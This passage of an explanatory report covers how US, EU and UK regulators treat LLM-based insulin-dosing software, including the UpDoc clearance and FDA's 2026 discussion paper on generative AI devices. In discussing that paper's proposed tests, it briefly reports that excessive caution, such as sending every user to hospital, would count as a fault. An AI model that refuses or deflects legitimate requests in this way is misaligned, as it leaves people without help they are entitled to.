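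Innolitics reports that FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for stronger monitoring. The consultancy, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours the idea because early studies are expensive and test only one version of a product. This argument is good for an assistant that summarises last month's glucose but weaker for insulin doses, because unexpected faults would be discovered through patients taking the wrong dose.

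Model updates make monitoring harder. A language model's maker can change it without any action by the app developer, and Innolitics advises developers to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice of changes. Users of a consumer chatbot can't negotiate such terms, and a chat app may run a different model from one month to the next under the same name.

A short retest after an update can miss a decline in accuracy. If the update doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%, 300 questions would produce about six failures instead of three, a difference that chance could explain. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes about 2,300 separate questions for each version. Asking both versions the same questions reduces that number, because testers can look at the answers that changed.

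### US rules for insulin software

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exemption doesn't cover software meant to analyse a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system". FDA's guidance on the law, revised on 6 January 2026, describes such systems as taking "continuous, near-continuous, or otherwise streaming" measurements, as quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. A CGM takes measurements of this kind. Software that supports decisions by patients and caregivers, rather than clinicians, is also generally a device, according to the training provider CITI Program. An app sold to read a patient's CGM data and suggest insulin therefore falls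 outside the exemption for both reasons.

FDA's *Product Classification* has a category for software that calculates insulin doses from CGM values. BlueStar's calculator, which FDA cleared in 2023 for adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, requires a prescription, according to Innolitics. MODI, an app that adjusts insulin in type 2 diabetes, also requires a prescription and was cleared in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance*.

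The most relevant clearance for LLMs is UpDoc's, granted in December 2025. Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model. According to the law firm Steptoe, the language model talks with the patient, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the targets and the rules for changing them. The app is for adults with type 2 diabetes, and patients with type 1 must not use it.

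If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, according to the company's summary in the clearance letter from FDA (2025). The model therefore doesn't have to judge whether the symptom is serious, the kind of judgement that ChatGPT Health got wrong when assessing ketoacidosis.

FDA did not require proof that patients do better with UpDoc before clearing it. The maker had to show that the app was substantially equivalent to an older one, d-Nav, which had no voice or chat interface. FDA's decision summary lists "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". The company did provide software tests and studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. These matter for a conversational app because a fixed algorithm will calculate the wrong dose if a patient says "one fifteen" and the software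 records 150. FDA cleared SmartAdjust, which automates insulin delivery in type 2 diabetes, through the same route, but in that case it described a study of patients whose glucose control had improved.

The clearance also lists changes that UpDoc may make later without a new application, including carbohydrate counting and corrections before meals. Each change must keep the dose calculation deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. Each must also pass every test, with no unit conversion errors. A developer can meet these conditions for a formula, but not for a model that estimates carbohydrate from a photograph.

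### General chatbots and the 2026 discussion paper

A general chatbot will answer many of the questions UpDoc answers, without a prescription, a clinician's plan or FDA clearance. FDA regulates particular functions with a medical purpose, not language models as such. Its device rules generally don't apply to a company that offers a general chatbot and doesn't present it as an insulin calculator, but they do apply to a developer who builds the same model into an insulin app. The boundary isn't perfectly clear, because FDA can consider how a company promotes its product as well as how it labels it. Steptoe describes the UpDoc clearance as narrow, with a wide gap around it.

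On 18 August, FDA (2026) released a discussion paper that is its first attempt at a framework for generative AI in medical devices. Covington (2026) summarises the risk as depending on how far a function directs or takes action and on what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Telling a patient how to adjust basal insulin ranks as high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive. By that standard, "give a correction dose" is high-risk advice even if the chatbot doesn't specify the number of units.

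Several of the paper's proposed tests cover failures that occur in diabetes care. They check how a system handles unit conversions, implausible values, repeated and reworded questions, missing information, and conversations that move from general facts to treatment. Testers would also count excessive caution as a fault, so a system couldn't pass by sending everyone to hospital. Functions for patients may need tighter controls than functions for clinicians because patients are less able to spot mistakes, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

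None of this is binding. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that the paper isn't even draft guidance, and that some of its ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers. Patients, care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even a strict final version would apply to devices, so it might not cover the chatbots most people already have on their phones.

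### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also depends on the purpose a maker states for its product. Under Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions belongs in class IIa or higher. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body must assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold, so a company can't just declare its own insulin calculator safe. Great Britain has separate regulations, but they also depend on the intended purpose. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose therefore falls into much the same regulatory gap in Europe as in the United States.

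Professional bodies can advise patients about products that device law doesn't cover. DTN-UK's January 2026 statement warns against relying on AI for urgent decisions, especially insulin adjustments. It recommends checking answers against reliable data and giving the chatbot specifics, such as a food's weight or a record's exact dates. It also mentions advice to freeze insulin, which is dangerous because freezing ruins the insulin.

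Tim Street wrote the statement and also ran Diabettech's tests of carbohydrate estimates and pump settings, so the statement and the tests are not independent. Its advice is sound, but it leaves the hardest part to the user. A dose of 7.4 units for a sandwich would pass a sense check by anyone who doesn't know that the right dose is 4.

### Measuring actual harm

None of the main studies of LLM advice on insulin doses followed patients who acted on it, so the studies can identify dangerous advice but can't measure how often it puts someone in hospital.

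Routine records would also miss many cases, so a low number of reports would be weak evidence of safety. Makers of cleared devices must report serious adverse events to the FDA, but this duty usually does not cover general chatbots because they lack device status. A hospital that treats someone for severe hypoglycaemia will record the glucose value and probably the insulin dose, but it will learn that the dose came from a chatbot only if somebody asks and the patient remembers or admits it.

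Hospitals could close part of this gap by asking every patient admitted with severe hypoglycaemia or DKA how they decided on their recent insulin doses and whether an app or chatbot was involved. They would also need the same information from similar patients who were not admitted. Finding that 10% of admitted patients had used a chatbot for doses would be alarming if only 2% of the other patients had done so, but not if 10% of them had too.
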